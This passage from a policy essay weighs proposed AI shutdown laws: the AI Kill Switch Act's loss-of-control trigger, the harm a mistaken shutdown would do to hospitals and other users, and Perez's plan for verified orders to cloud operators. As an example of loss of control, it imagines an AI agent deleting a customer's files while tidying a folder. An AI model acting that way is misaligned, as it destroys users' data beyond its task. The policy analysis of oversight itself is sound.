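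A broad trigger creates the opposite danger, a mistaken shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, pursuing an unintended goal is enough to count as loss of control. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files while tidying a folder would arguably meet that test. The proportionality requirement should rule out a full shutdown in such a case, but if one were ordered by mistake, a judge might not correct it for weeks. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a related objection to the federal proposals and to California's November 2026 recommendations, arguing that a power is of little use if nobody knows what evidence triggers it or has tested the shutdown procedure.

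### Hospitals and untested switches

A model may serve thousands of organizations, and a shutdown would cut them all off at once. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The AI Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules on shutdown capability. It doesn't expressly require this for an emergency order, and the company has to warn users only after receiving one. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. That would make a shutdown safer, but preparing would take years and cost money that these organizations may not have.

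Some orders may also be impossible to carry out. Perez's incident data include 35 cases in which an autonomous system caused harm and nobody had both the means and the authority to stop it. In 30 of them the technical means were missing. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so the data are weak evidence about data centers. Still, they support the bill's requirement that developers maintain a working shutdown capability. The bill doesn't require drills, unlike the British amendment that the government rejected in September.

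### An order that binds the operator too

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required AI developers, and in some circumstances the operators of computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The governor vetoed it.

Perez proposes a federal power over companies that supply computing, host models or carry an agent's requests to outside tools. Officials could order these companies to interrupt a specified activity to avert serious and imminent harm. For each order, officials would give reasons, limit disruption to other customers, and specify what must happen before the system could restart. The order would expire after a short period unless they renewed it. The companies would agree on a shutdown plan before the system went into use. They would also need a way to verify each order, because an attacker could otherwise shut down a data center by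 impersonating an official.

In the test case, this power would let officials order the cloud company to stop the developer's system even though the developer refused, without interrupting other customers' work. Officials would still have to prove that serious harm was imminent, and they would need a separate order for every other American cloud company that hosted a copy.
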